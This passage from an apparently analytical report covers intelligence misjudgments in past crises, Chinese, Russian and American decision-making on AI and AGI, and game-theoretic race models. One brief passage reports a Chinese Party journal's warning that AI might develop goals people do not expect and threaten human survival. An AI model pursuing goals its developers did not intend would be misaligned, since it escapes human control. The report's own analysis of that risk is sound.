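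Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, faults Kent's analysts for never testing their assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. According to Smith, Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive, feared that it would invade Cuba, and calculated that working missiles there would prevent an invasion. The hostility that the analysts expected to restrain him was therefore one of his reasons for sending the missiles.

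The CIA's director, John McCone, had predicted the missiles in August. He reasoned that the Soviets would not install advanced air defenses in Cuba unless they had something valuable to hide. Still, Kent gives a good reason why analysts should not always prepare for the worst. Policymakers who hear only worst cases will either stop listening or be frightened into "a drastically wrong policy decision". Even after the photographs, American intelligence missed that the Soviet force in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Several of President Kennedy's advisers were urging him to invade.

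Israel's intelligence officers also relied on a theory that had once been correct. They believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory was based on good secret information about Egyptian thinking. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war. He only needed to get his army across the Suez Canal and force a negotiation, not defeat Israel. When Egyptian troops massed at the canal in the fall of 1973, Israeli military intelligence mistook the buildup for an exercise.

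An apparent false alarm in the spring of 1973 contributed to Israel's misjudgment that October. Israel had called up some of its forces at considerable expense, although its head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. When no attack came, Zeira appeared to have been right, and his critics grew nervous. He still rated the chance of war as low the day before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Nobody can tell from this record whether the spring alarm was a mistake, because the call-up may have helped deter Sadat.

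### The attack on China's bomb that never came

The Kennedy administration had plenty of warning that China was building a nuclear weapon, and had to decide whether to use force to prevent it. This is the closest precedent for deciding whether to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI program. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser told CIA director John McCone that the country's leaders were most concerned about Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified records, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities or sending covert raiders. American officials also discussed an attack with senior Taiwanese officials. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or tolerate American action. Khrushchev wasn't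 interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

Meanwhile, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson studied what China would do with a nuclear bomb. He found that China could use it mainly to deter an attack on its own territory. The United States would remain so much stronger that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". Johnson expected more of what China was already doing, such as border fighting and support for revolutionaries, and concluded that American policy needed no change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk welcomed the study.

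The article's title gives President Lyndon Johnson too much credit. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows that officials had several other reasons to hesitate before attacking China's nuclear sites. They weren't sure they had found all the important ones, and bombing those they knew about would probably only delay the program. The Soviet Union would not help. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate less likely to start a war. In September 1964 he and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, but left open the possibility of one if fighting with China broke out for another reason.

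China tested its bomb, which used uranium, on October 16, 1964. American analysts had expected a later test and a plutonium bomb. These errors would have mattered to anyone choosing targets, but the forecast of what China would do with the bomb was good. The case supports restraint when a rival would still be much weaker even with its new technology. It applies less to AGI, at least for leaders who believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage.

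### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. In the best-known account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Historians still disagree about whether this is true.

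The main evidence for the 1983 war scare is a 1990 report by a presidential advisory board with access to American intelligence files. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes its findings. Soviet forces sent more than 36 intelligence flights to watch NATO's Able Archer exercise, suspended other military flights for about a week and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would deliver them. The board believed that some of these forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It also accused American agencies of mirror-imaging, because they had assumed that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a world war.

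Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the readiness of American forces. He later asked in a memo what might have happened if he had chosen differently. The State Department removed the memo from an official history, and the National Security Archive (2025) then republished it.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues from Eastern Bloc archives that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. It traces most of the story to one man, the KGB officer and British agent Oleg Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegram he described. East German officers knew the script of NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise beforehand. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which would be strange timing if anyone feared a hidden attack. The Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, discussed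 only domestic business at its next meeting. When a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles in September, the officer on duty dismissed the alarm and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

Miles is probably right that no Soviet leader considered striking first. American intelligence could show what Soviet units were doing but not why, and much of the case for a near-disaster depends on guesses about their motives. His evidence is less conclusive about how worried the military was. Important Soviet archives are still closed, and retired generals may not want to admit they were afraid. The National Security Archive quotes a confidential Soviet military analysis from early 1984 that said NATO's exercises had been difficult to tell from real preparations for an attack.

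The dispute also concerns an early attempt to anticipate a rival by computer. The KGB and its allies were building a system called RYaN to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Its proposed indicators included unusually full parking lots at government buildings and the mass slaughter of livestock. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it, so Moscow could be frightened by reports that its own requests had produced. The advisory board thought this had happened. Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project, that its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986, and that many of the people who knew it best distrusted it. If he is right, their distrust was a safeguard that a government with more faith in its software would lack.

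Whatever the truth, the scare seems to have done some good. A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them.

### Ukraine, 2022

The American warning about Ukraine partly succeeded. From late 2021 US officials told allies, and then the public, that Russia was preparing a large invasion. They were right, although many European governments doubted them until the last days before it began. The head of the French armed forces later explained that his country's analysts had thought Russia's losses from conquering Ukraine would be far too great and that President Putin had other options. Almost exactly the same reasoning had misled Kent's office 60 years earlier.

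The French judged the difficulty of the war more accurately than the Americans, who thought that Kyiv might fall within days. Analysts could count Russian tanks, but they had no good measure of how badly Russian commanders had prepared or how hard Ukrainians would fight. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to fight. The mistake mattered because governments that expect a country to be defeated quickly have less reason to send it weapons. Cohen had found the same gap in intelligence from 1950, between knowing that an army would attack and knowing how well it would fight.

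American agencies also had advantages they may not have when predicting decisions about AI. Well over 100,000 Russian soldiers had gathered near Ukraine's borders, where even commercial satellites could photograph them. A decision to sabotage a data center might leave no such trace. Although the warning helped Ukraine and its allies prepare, it did not stop Putin from invading.

### Why the mistakes recur

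A misperception is a mistaken belief about a rival's abilities, intentions or likely reactions. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argues that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, and that this is often sensible. Most reports are ambiguous, and many of the surprising ones are wrong. In September 1962, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. But an analyst who changed her mind every time a Cuban refugee reported a missile would have been wrong far more often than Kent. So telling analysts to keep an open mind doesn't help much.

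Jervis also found that governments tend to see a rival as more united and calculating than it is, as Washington did when it treated Moscow and Beijing as one actor. They also find it hard to believe that anyone could sincerely fear them, which makes the security dilemma worse. But governments can also make the opposite mistake and take an expansionist rival for a frightened one. Threats may provoke a frightened rival, while reassurance may encourage one that wants to expand, so a policy that would prevent war with one kind of rival can make war more likely with the other.

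Knowing about mirror-imaging isn't enough to prevent it. Kent called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of his trade, and critics who presented it as a new idea irritated him. He also doubted role-playing was a reliable cure. One intelligence service set up an imitation Kremlin staff that included former communists, and they produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. Smith thinks Kent's analysts still gave their imaginary Soviet leader a Western mind, with a good understanding of American public opinion. Smith recommends that analysts write down their assumptions and test them against competing explanations. This might have exposed the weak point in the Cuba estimate, though he admits it might not have changed the conclusion.

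### Are wars ever accidents?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey studied wars since 1700 for *The Causes of War* (1973) and concluded that none was accidental. Leaders often fail to foresee how long and bloody a war will be, but they choose to fight. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, makes a similar argument in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024). An accident or a clash between patrols may cause a crisis, but leaders still decide whether to escalate, and they usually find a way not to.

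The cases in this section mostly support the view that wars usually begin by decision rather than by accident. Leaders in Tokyo, Beijing, Cairo and Moscow all decided on war weeks or months before it began or widened. The destruction of the Korean airliner, the sort of accident that people feared might start a war, did not start one.

However, a leader can deliberately choose war because of a mistaken belief. Japan's leaders expected the Americans to settle, and Putin expected Ukraine to collapse. Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two governments disagree about their relative strength, which means that at least one of them is wrong. So misperception is still dangerous on his account, which suggests that governments should worry less about a stray signal or a malfunction and more about what a rival's leaders believe a war would achieve.

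Nuclear weapons are a reason not to rely too heavily on Blainey's argument. There have been few serious nuclear crises, so the absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show that the risk is small. In October 1962, by some accounts, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force him to surface. Khrushchev had not ordered it. An AI system that could act faster than leaders can deliberate would raise the same difficulty, since the argument assumes that someone has time to choose.

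### The cases nobody remembers

Famous failures are a biased sample, because few historians write about an invasion that analysts correctly said would not happen. Kent, defending his own record, wrote that American estimates had been right about foreign governments in hundreds of cases. His office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year. Researchers who have scored large numbers of forecasts give a better idea of how often analysts are right.

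Looking only at disasters also makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. Anyone who works backward from a surprise attack will find reports that someone ignored, but there were probably similar reports about many attacks that never came, including the one Israel feared in the spring of 1973. Without those cases, it's impossible to know whether a sign such as troops massing at a border usually means war.

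For the same reason, these histories can't show how often misreading a rival leads to war. Governments misread each other constantly, and usually nothing much happens. The United States was wrong about the timing and design of China's first bomb, but the mistake made no difference because Washington had decided not to attack.

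## What is known about how China, Russia and the United States decide about AI?

Anyone can download a leading Chinese AI model and test it, but few people outside Xi Jinping's circle know what he expects from the technology, or what he would do if he thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead. This is almost the reverse of 1964, when American analysts were wrong about the design of China's bomb but right about what its leaders would do with it. The American government is more open than China's, but Chinese analysts who try to predict its decisions have to sort through contradictory statements from officials and from companies promoting their products.

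### Who decides in China

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces. He would almost certainly make any decision to sabotage an American laboratory or move against Taiwan. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee rank below him. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leadership's priorities into plans, and ministries and provinces compete to carry them out. Companies, most of them private, build the leading models.

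The best public evidence of Xi's thinking comes from Politburo study sessions, two-hour meetings about a subject he considers a priority, usually with an outside expert. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, and the newsletter ChinaTalk called its summary one of "precious few utterances" on the subject to come directly from Xi. In the official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stresses self-reliance and a strong focus on applying AI. He also wants better Chinese chips and software, and new laws and monitoring to deal with AI's risks.

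China's leaders are also pursuing technologies other than AI. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) estimates that the current Politburo has devoted about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023. The January 2026 session was about "future industries", which include nuclear fusion and quantum computing.

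China's main written plans for AI come from the State Council. The *New Generation AI Development Plan* of 2017 set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and called for AI in military command, wargaming and weapons. The "AI+" plan of August 2025, the fullest guide to current policy, directs officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

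China's leaders kept to these themes in 2026. On July 30 the Politburo called for carrying out AI+ in depth and building an "intelligent economy", according to Jiemian News's *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026). Two weeks earlier Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. He also urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a complaint that seems aimed at American export controls. In October Ding Xuexiang of the Standing Committee spoke to a group of foreign executives, including Tim Cook, about developing, applying and governing AI for the benefit of all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

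In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). That same week Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

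Two months later the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a similar warning. According to a summary on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), AI might develop goals people don't expect in an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the passage comes after others on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and the article doesn't call for slowing AI down. The article may reflect only the journal's view.

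### Does Beijing want AGI?

A state racing to build AGI has more reason to fear losing, so it matters whether China's leaders are trying to build it. Johnson (2025) makes the boldest case that they are, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington. He argues that AGI has moved from an implicit aim in 2017 to an explicit policy goal, and that Beijing can pursue the frontier and spread AI through the economy at the same time. In his view, applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China a form of general intelligence that it controls.

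His best evidence comes from local policy. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had returned from the United States. In 2023 the city published measures to promote AGI, including shared computing power and new ways of testing models. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a program for several kinds of general AI, including systems that act in the physical world. Some other local efforts look more like ordinary industrial promotion. Anhui province, for example, co-hosted a "general AI" competition with over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up there.

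Johnson's reading of the central government's texts is less convincing. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech doesn't use the term AGI, but thinks it presupposes the ambition to achieve it. The AI+ plan doesn't use the term either, so he points to "AGI-adjacent" capabilities such as AI agents and large general models. By that standard, almost any government with an AI policy is pursuing AGI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. In a newsletter that Personal Learnings reposted, he notes that the main texts seldom mention it.

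| Text or meeting | What it contains about AGI |
|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | One passing mention, of "data-driven" models and theory |
| Politburo study session, October 2018 | No mention, but Xi urges scientists into AI's "uncharted zones" |
| Politburo meeting on the economy, April 2023 | A call to attach importance to developing it |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | No mention |
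| AI+ plan, August 2025 | No mention |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | A promise to "explore development paths" for it |

Even the mentions are ambiguous, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which need not match people at everything. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the milder reading is getting harder to defend, because the Five-Year Plan distinguishes the term from general-purpose large models. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reads the same line of the plan as a sign of caution, because exploring paths to AGI does not commit China to taking any of them. Both could be right, since Beijing may now mean AGI when it uses the term but not have decided how much to spend on it.

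Spending should be better evidence than wording, but China's shortage of advanced chips makes its spending hard to interpret. *Transformer* finds no concerted effort to centralize China's computing power, which a state-led AGI program would need. It also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. This evidence doesn't show how much of Beijing's restraint is a choice, because a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips might also turn to factories and hospitals, where smaller models are useful. China's use of a large new supply of chips, from its own factories or from a relaxation of American controls, would be more revealing.

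Chinese companies are clearer about wanting AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript in which the founder of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, says that Moonshot has the same goal. He calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people think. The evidence for his view has been growing. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI. In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), considers self-improving AI a critical path to AGI. The company wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

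The companies' ambitions are not necessarily the state's. Johnson quotes the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, as a sign of what the Party-state now believes, but the quote only shows what an executive was willing to say in public. Chinese scientists also tend to expect a slower route to AGI than Americans do, through robots and feedback from the physical world, not through sudden advances in software, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes. That route suits a country with few advanced chips and many factories. Expecting it might also make Chinese leaders slower to believe that an American laboratory was close to a breakthrough.

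In his report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AI and finds some truth in each. This conclusion fits the evidence better than Johnson's. Several companies want AGI, some cities subsidize work on it, and the central government mostly wants useful applications while keeping open the option of pursuing AGI. For anyone trying to anticipate Beijing, that option may matter more than the present goal. If Xi decided that AGI was urgent, he would already have capable laboratories and a research institute to work with, though not enough chips.

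Writers in official publications are also still arguing over what AI is. In the Party journal article *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang (2026) insists that AI is a tool and not a new form of life, and warns that confusing the two could lead to strategic misjudgment. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, Fan (2026) accepts that society needs AGI, but only if people can observe and constrain it. Fan, who works at a research center of the industry ministry, doubts that developers can build a powerful system first and add safeguards later. Neither writer treats AGI as a prize for the first state to build it.

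### What Chinese officers and engineers write

Military writing is more anxious. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University, is the fullest study of it in this report. It covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The articles total more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and most of the authors are officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics.

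Ninety of these 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Interest was minimal until 2015. It grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese authors took as a plan to use AI to widen America's military lead, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. That year the White House also published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists saw as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China released its own plan nine months later, and some foreign analysts think it borrowed heavily from the American reports.

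The Chinese articles are mostly about catching up, although Americans often worry that China is winning. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the army's National Defence University who co-wrote the most cited article in the sample, was especially worried. In a separate piece in 2016, he argued that an army could catch up in mechanization by buying equipment and in information technology by taking its time, but that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". This is close to the belief that a rival's lead will be large and permanent, which makes preventive war attractive in the bargaining model.

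Hu's remark shows that a senior military scholar could express this belief in public, but it doesn't show that Xi shares it. Searching titles for "intelligent" and "military" also tends to select enthusiasts. A few authors disagreed with the enthusiasts. In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that rushing AI into the army on the basis of "maximized imagination" would bring confusion and disorder. The study uses only open sources, so it leaves out secret plans. Its sources also end in 2022, before Chinese officers had much time to take account of ChatGPT.

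The army does officially aim to "intelligentize" its forces by building AI into them, partly to gain an edge on the United States. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), it is uncertain whether China can do this. The army could also want AI for targeting and command while having little interest in AGI, and analysts confuse these two goals when they treat every Chinese military AI project as part of an AGI race.

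### Would China rather follow than interfere?

If China's leaders are content to follow closely behind the United States, as Mueller suggests they may be, they have little reason to attack American laboratories. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, expect Americans to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can build on the results.

China's leaders may not want to follow, however. Yang, who wants China to lead, describes "follow-style innovation" as a bad habit that has made Chinese researchers good at improving other people's ideas but weaker at finding new ones. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which suggests that he isn't content with second place. The companies' practice of following is well documented, but the leadership's willingness to continue it is inferred from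 that practice and from policies that stress applications.

Following American companies also depends on access to their systems. Chan said on the Brookings podcast that Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude models, but that Anthropic was tightening its controls. If American companies kept their best systems to themselves, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Chinese leaders would also know less about how far behind they were, and might then begin to think more like Hu.

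Three discoveries would most change the current understanding of how China decides about AI. One would be that the state was pooling the country's best chips for a single project. Another would be that it had ordered Chinese companies to stop releasing their models openly, which might mean that Beijing had started to conceal its progress. The most important would be good evidence of what Xi's advisers tell him about whether an American lead could ever be reversed.

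### Russia

Russia's leaders talk about AI in grand terms but have far fewer resources to develop it than China or the United States. In September 2017 President Putin told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He approved a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. In November 2025 he called for Russia to develop its own generative AI to avoid depending on foreign systems. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex build the best-known Russian models, which are far behind the world's most advanced.

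Russia's armed forces have concentrated on battlefield uses of AI. The defense ministry set up a department for AI in 2022. In Ukraine, Russian forces have used drones with software that can keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. Russia has also resisted new limits, and it was one of only four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Chinese military writers in the Lancaster study mention Russia more than any country except the United States. Some thought in 2017 that Russia was ahead of China in the practical use of military AI.

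Predictions of how Russia would respond to another country's AGI rest almost entirely on inference. Russia can't win a race to AGI, so it has more reason to copy or steal the technology, or to adapt Chinese models that anyone can download. It also depends on nuclear weapons for its standing as a great power, so it would probably worry most about American AI that could find its submarines and mobile missiles, or stop its missiles after launch. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is consistent with this worry, but the program began before anyone was close to AGI.

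The most important unknown is whether Russia is putting modern AI into its nuclear warning and command systems. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was meant to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but nobody outside Russia knows how much it has been updated. If AI helped decide whether an attack was under way, a false alarm like the one in September 1983 might not reach an officer free to dismiss it.

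### Who decides in Washington

The American president can order a strike or a covert operation, and the Commerce Department controls chip exports. But private companies own the most capable models and decide from week to week how fast to develop them. So Beijing has to anticipate the decisions of a handful of chief executives as well as those of the president.

Official US policy toward China has changed sharply, though both recent administrations have spoken of a race. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Several of its officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and might give whoever built it a lasting advantage. Axios wrote in January 2025 that every move by Biden's team "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

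Under President Trump, many officials have defined winning differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI chief, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology instead of Chinese, which is an argument for selling chips rather than withholding them. Transformer reports that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had disproved.

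Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to believe almost the opposite. In Thompson's article, Sheehan says Bessent thinks that if America lost AI to China it would be "all over", because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan adds that nuclear specialists find this hard to accept. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that AI has no finish line, and notes that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Trump's own view is hard to determine. In September he wrote that whoever won AI would win, but by late November he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

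### How far do the companies shape American policy?

*Transformer* presents much evidence that companies have used fear of China to get what they want. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Some leading figures in the industry raised over $100 million for a political fund that opposes policies it thinks would help China gain AI superiority.

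This shows that companies have made the argument, but not how many decisions it changed. The companies also disagree. Anthropic wants tight controls on chips for China, and its *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's position and Trump's has been closer to Nvidia's, so each administration may have listened to the companies it already agreed with.

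Appointments are probably a more important channel of influence. Before joining Trump's White House, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has fought AI regulation, and Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI. Under Biden, several officials who worked on the chip controls had ties to research centers with a strong interest in advanced AI. *Transformer* has criticized those centers, although its main funder also funds some of them, as the article discloses.

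Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, thinks American officials often talk of a race to justify policies they want for other reasons. He considers the race a more genuine motive in China. If he's right, a Chinese analyst who takes every American speech about the race literally will overestimate how much Washington would risk to win it. Dismissing all of these speeches could be more dangerous, though, because some officials clearly believe what they say.

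Export rules, budgets and published plans document American policy in peacetime well, but they don't show what a president would do if he heard that China was close to AGI. Advisers who propose sabotage or strikes don't speak for him. Evidence that the government had set a threshold for using force or for taking control of an American laboratory would add most to what is known. It would also help to know whether Trump shares Bessent's view or Krishnan's.

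### How China reads American policy

Chinese writers tend to see export controls as an attempt to hold their country back, but many also see them as useful. Yang argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. He thinks the "blockade", combined with enormous demand from Chinese industry, could free China from the Western habit of relying on ever more chips and electricity. Some of this optimism may be making the best of a bad situation, since he admits in the same article that China still depends on others for high-end training chips.

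Chan and Edelman partly agree with him. Chan thinks the controls have pushed China to build its own supply chain for chips, which no country has managed alone. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions gave economic nationalists in Beijing influence they would not otherwise have had. But Xi was calling for self-reliance in core technologies well before 2022, and we can't observe what China would have done without the controls, so their effect may never be known.

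The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". When it came out, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, but it fits the security dilemma, because words meant to rally Americans also gave Chinese officials, probably unintentionally, a reason to distrust any proposal for restraint.

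Chinese analysts also notice the disagreements in Washington. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, describes Bessent as the main force behind American AI policy and reports that he has encouraged leading companies to discuss giving about 5 percent of their shares to an entity the government chooses. Zhou also notes that American forces reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran, while the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He concludes that the US government is deeply divided over who controls AI.

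This reading is perceptive, and much less crude than the American picture of China as a single actor. But Zhou also lists Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, among the US government's efforts to secure its advantage, although private companies announced it and are supposed to pay for it. Kreps warned that a rival might mistake a company's decision for a government's, and this looks like a mild case. It would be more serious if Beijing mistook a company's release of a powerful hacking model for a government decision.

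The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail. Xiao, Sun and colleagues, writing in a collection from Tsinghua University, were already urging cooperation on AI safety before Trump visited Beijing in May. Their work is evidence that respected Chinese scholars want an agreement, but it doesn't show what Xi would give up for one.

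### Closed leaderships and talkative companies

A closed leadership's views are hard to infer because it reveals so little. When a Politburo summary leaves out AGI, the leaders may have no interest in it, may be hiding their interest, or may not have agreed on what to say. The texts are also mainly instructions to officials, who need to know what to build this year rather than what Xi fears might happen in 2030. Analysts give great weight to the few words they have, and Johnson and Chan have reached opposite conclusions from much the same documents.

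Company executives talk about AI constantly, but their statements are also meant to attract investors, recruit engineers and influence regulators. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and the AI plan China published that year mentioned AGI once.

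Analysts can check a closed leadership's words against actions that are hard to fake, such as where it sends its chips. With companies, comparing what they tell different audiences helps, since an executive has reason to exaggerate progress to investors but may play it down to a regulator. Chinese companies are becoming easier to study this way because some now hold earnings calls, and Chorzempa draws on these calls for his claim about self-improving AI.

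Neither method reveals what a government would do with a company's system in a crisis. Xi could take over a Chinese laboratory's work with little warning. An American president might try to do the same, but the company could resist in court or in public. Even its chief executive may not know how such a dispute would end, so the Chinese government could not learn the outcome from everything the company publishes.

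## What can game theory say about a rival's choices?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts can use it to work out what a leader with certain beliefs about AI would do, and which belief would have to change before he did something else, but not what Xi or Trump actually believes. The bargaining model of preventive war is about when a declining state would attack, while most game-theoretic models of AI are about an earlier choice, whether to hurry to build AGI or hold back.

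### The prisoner's dilemma

The police arrest two people for a robbery and hold them in separate cells. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. The table gives made-up prison sentences in years, with the first prisoner's listed first.

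| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner stays silent | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| First prisoner confesses | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

The first prisoner doesn't need to know what the second will do. Confessing saves the first a year if the second stays silent, and five years if the second confesses. Game theorists call a choice dominant when it is best whatever the other player does. Confessing is dominant for the second prisoner too, so both confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one each by staying silent. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own choice. A promise to stay silent wouldn't help, since each would still gain by breaking it.

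Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950 and got two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. In theory, the players should have betrayed each other every time, but they didn't. The game still became the most common model of the nuclear arms race, with arming in place of confessing, and many people now describe the race to AGI that way.

### RAND's model of the race

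Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the game to two countries such as the United States and China. By AGI they mean a technology that breaks sharply with existing AI and has payoffs on a different scale. They assume exactly one country will develop it first. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to a baseline pace or accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The result depends on four quantities, and both countries have the same beliefs about them.

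- A is what the first country to build AGI gains from developing and using it.
- B is what the other country gains by adopting AGI once its rival has built it.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, their chances are even.
- c is the cost that each country bears if either of them accelerates. It covers disasters such as losing control of the system, its misuse to make weapons, and a war between great powers. (It is not the c of the bargaining model, which was the cost of a war.)

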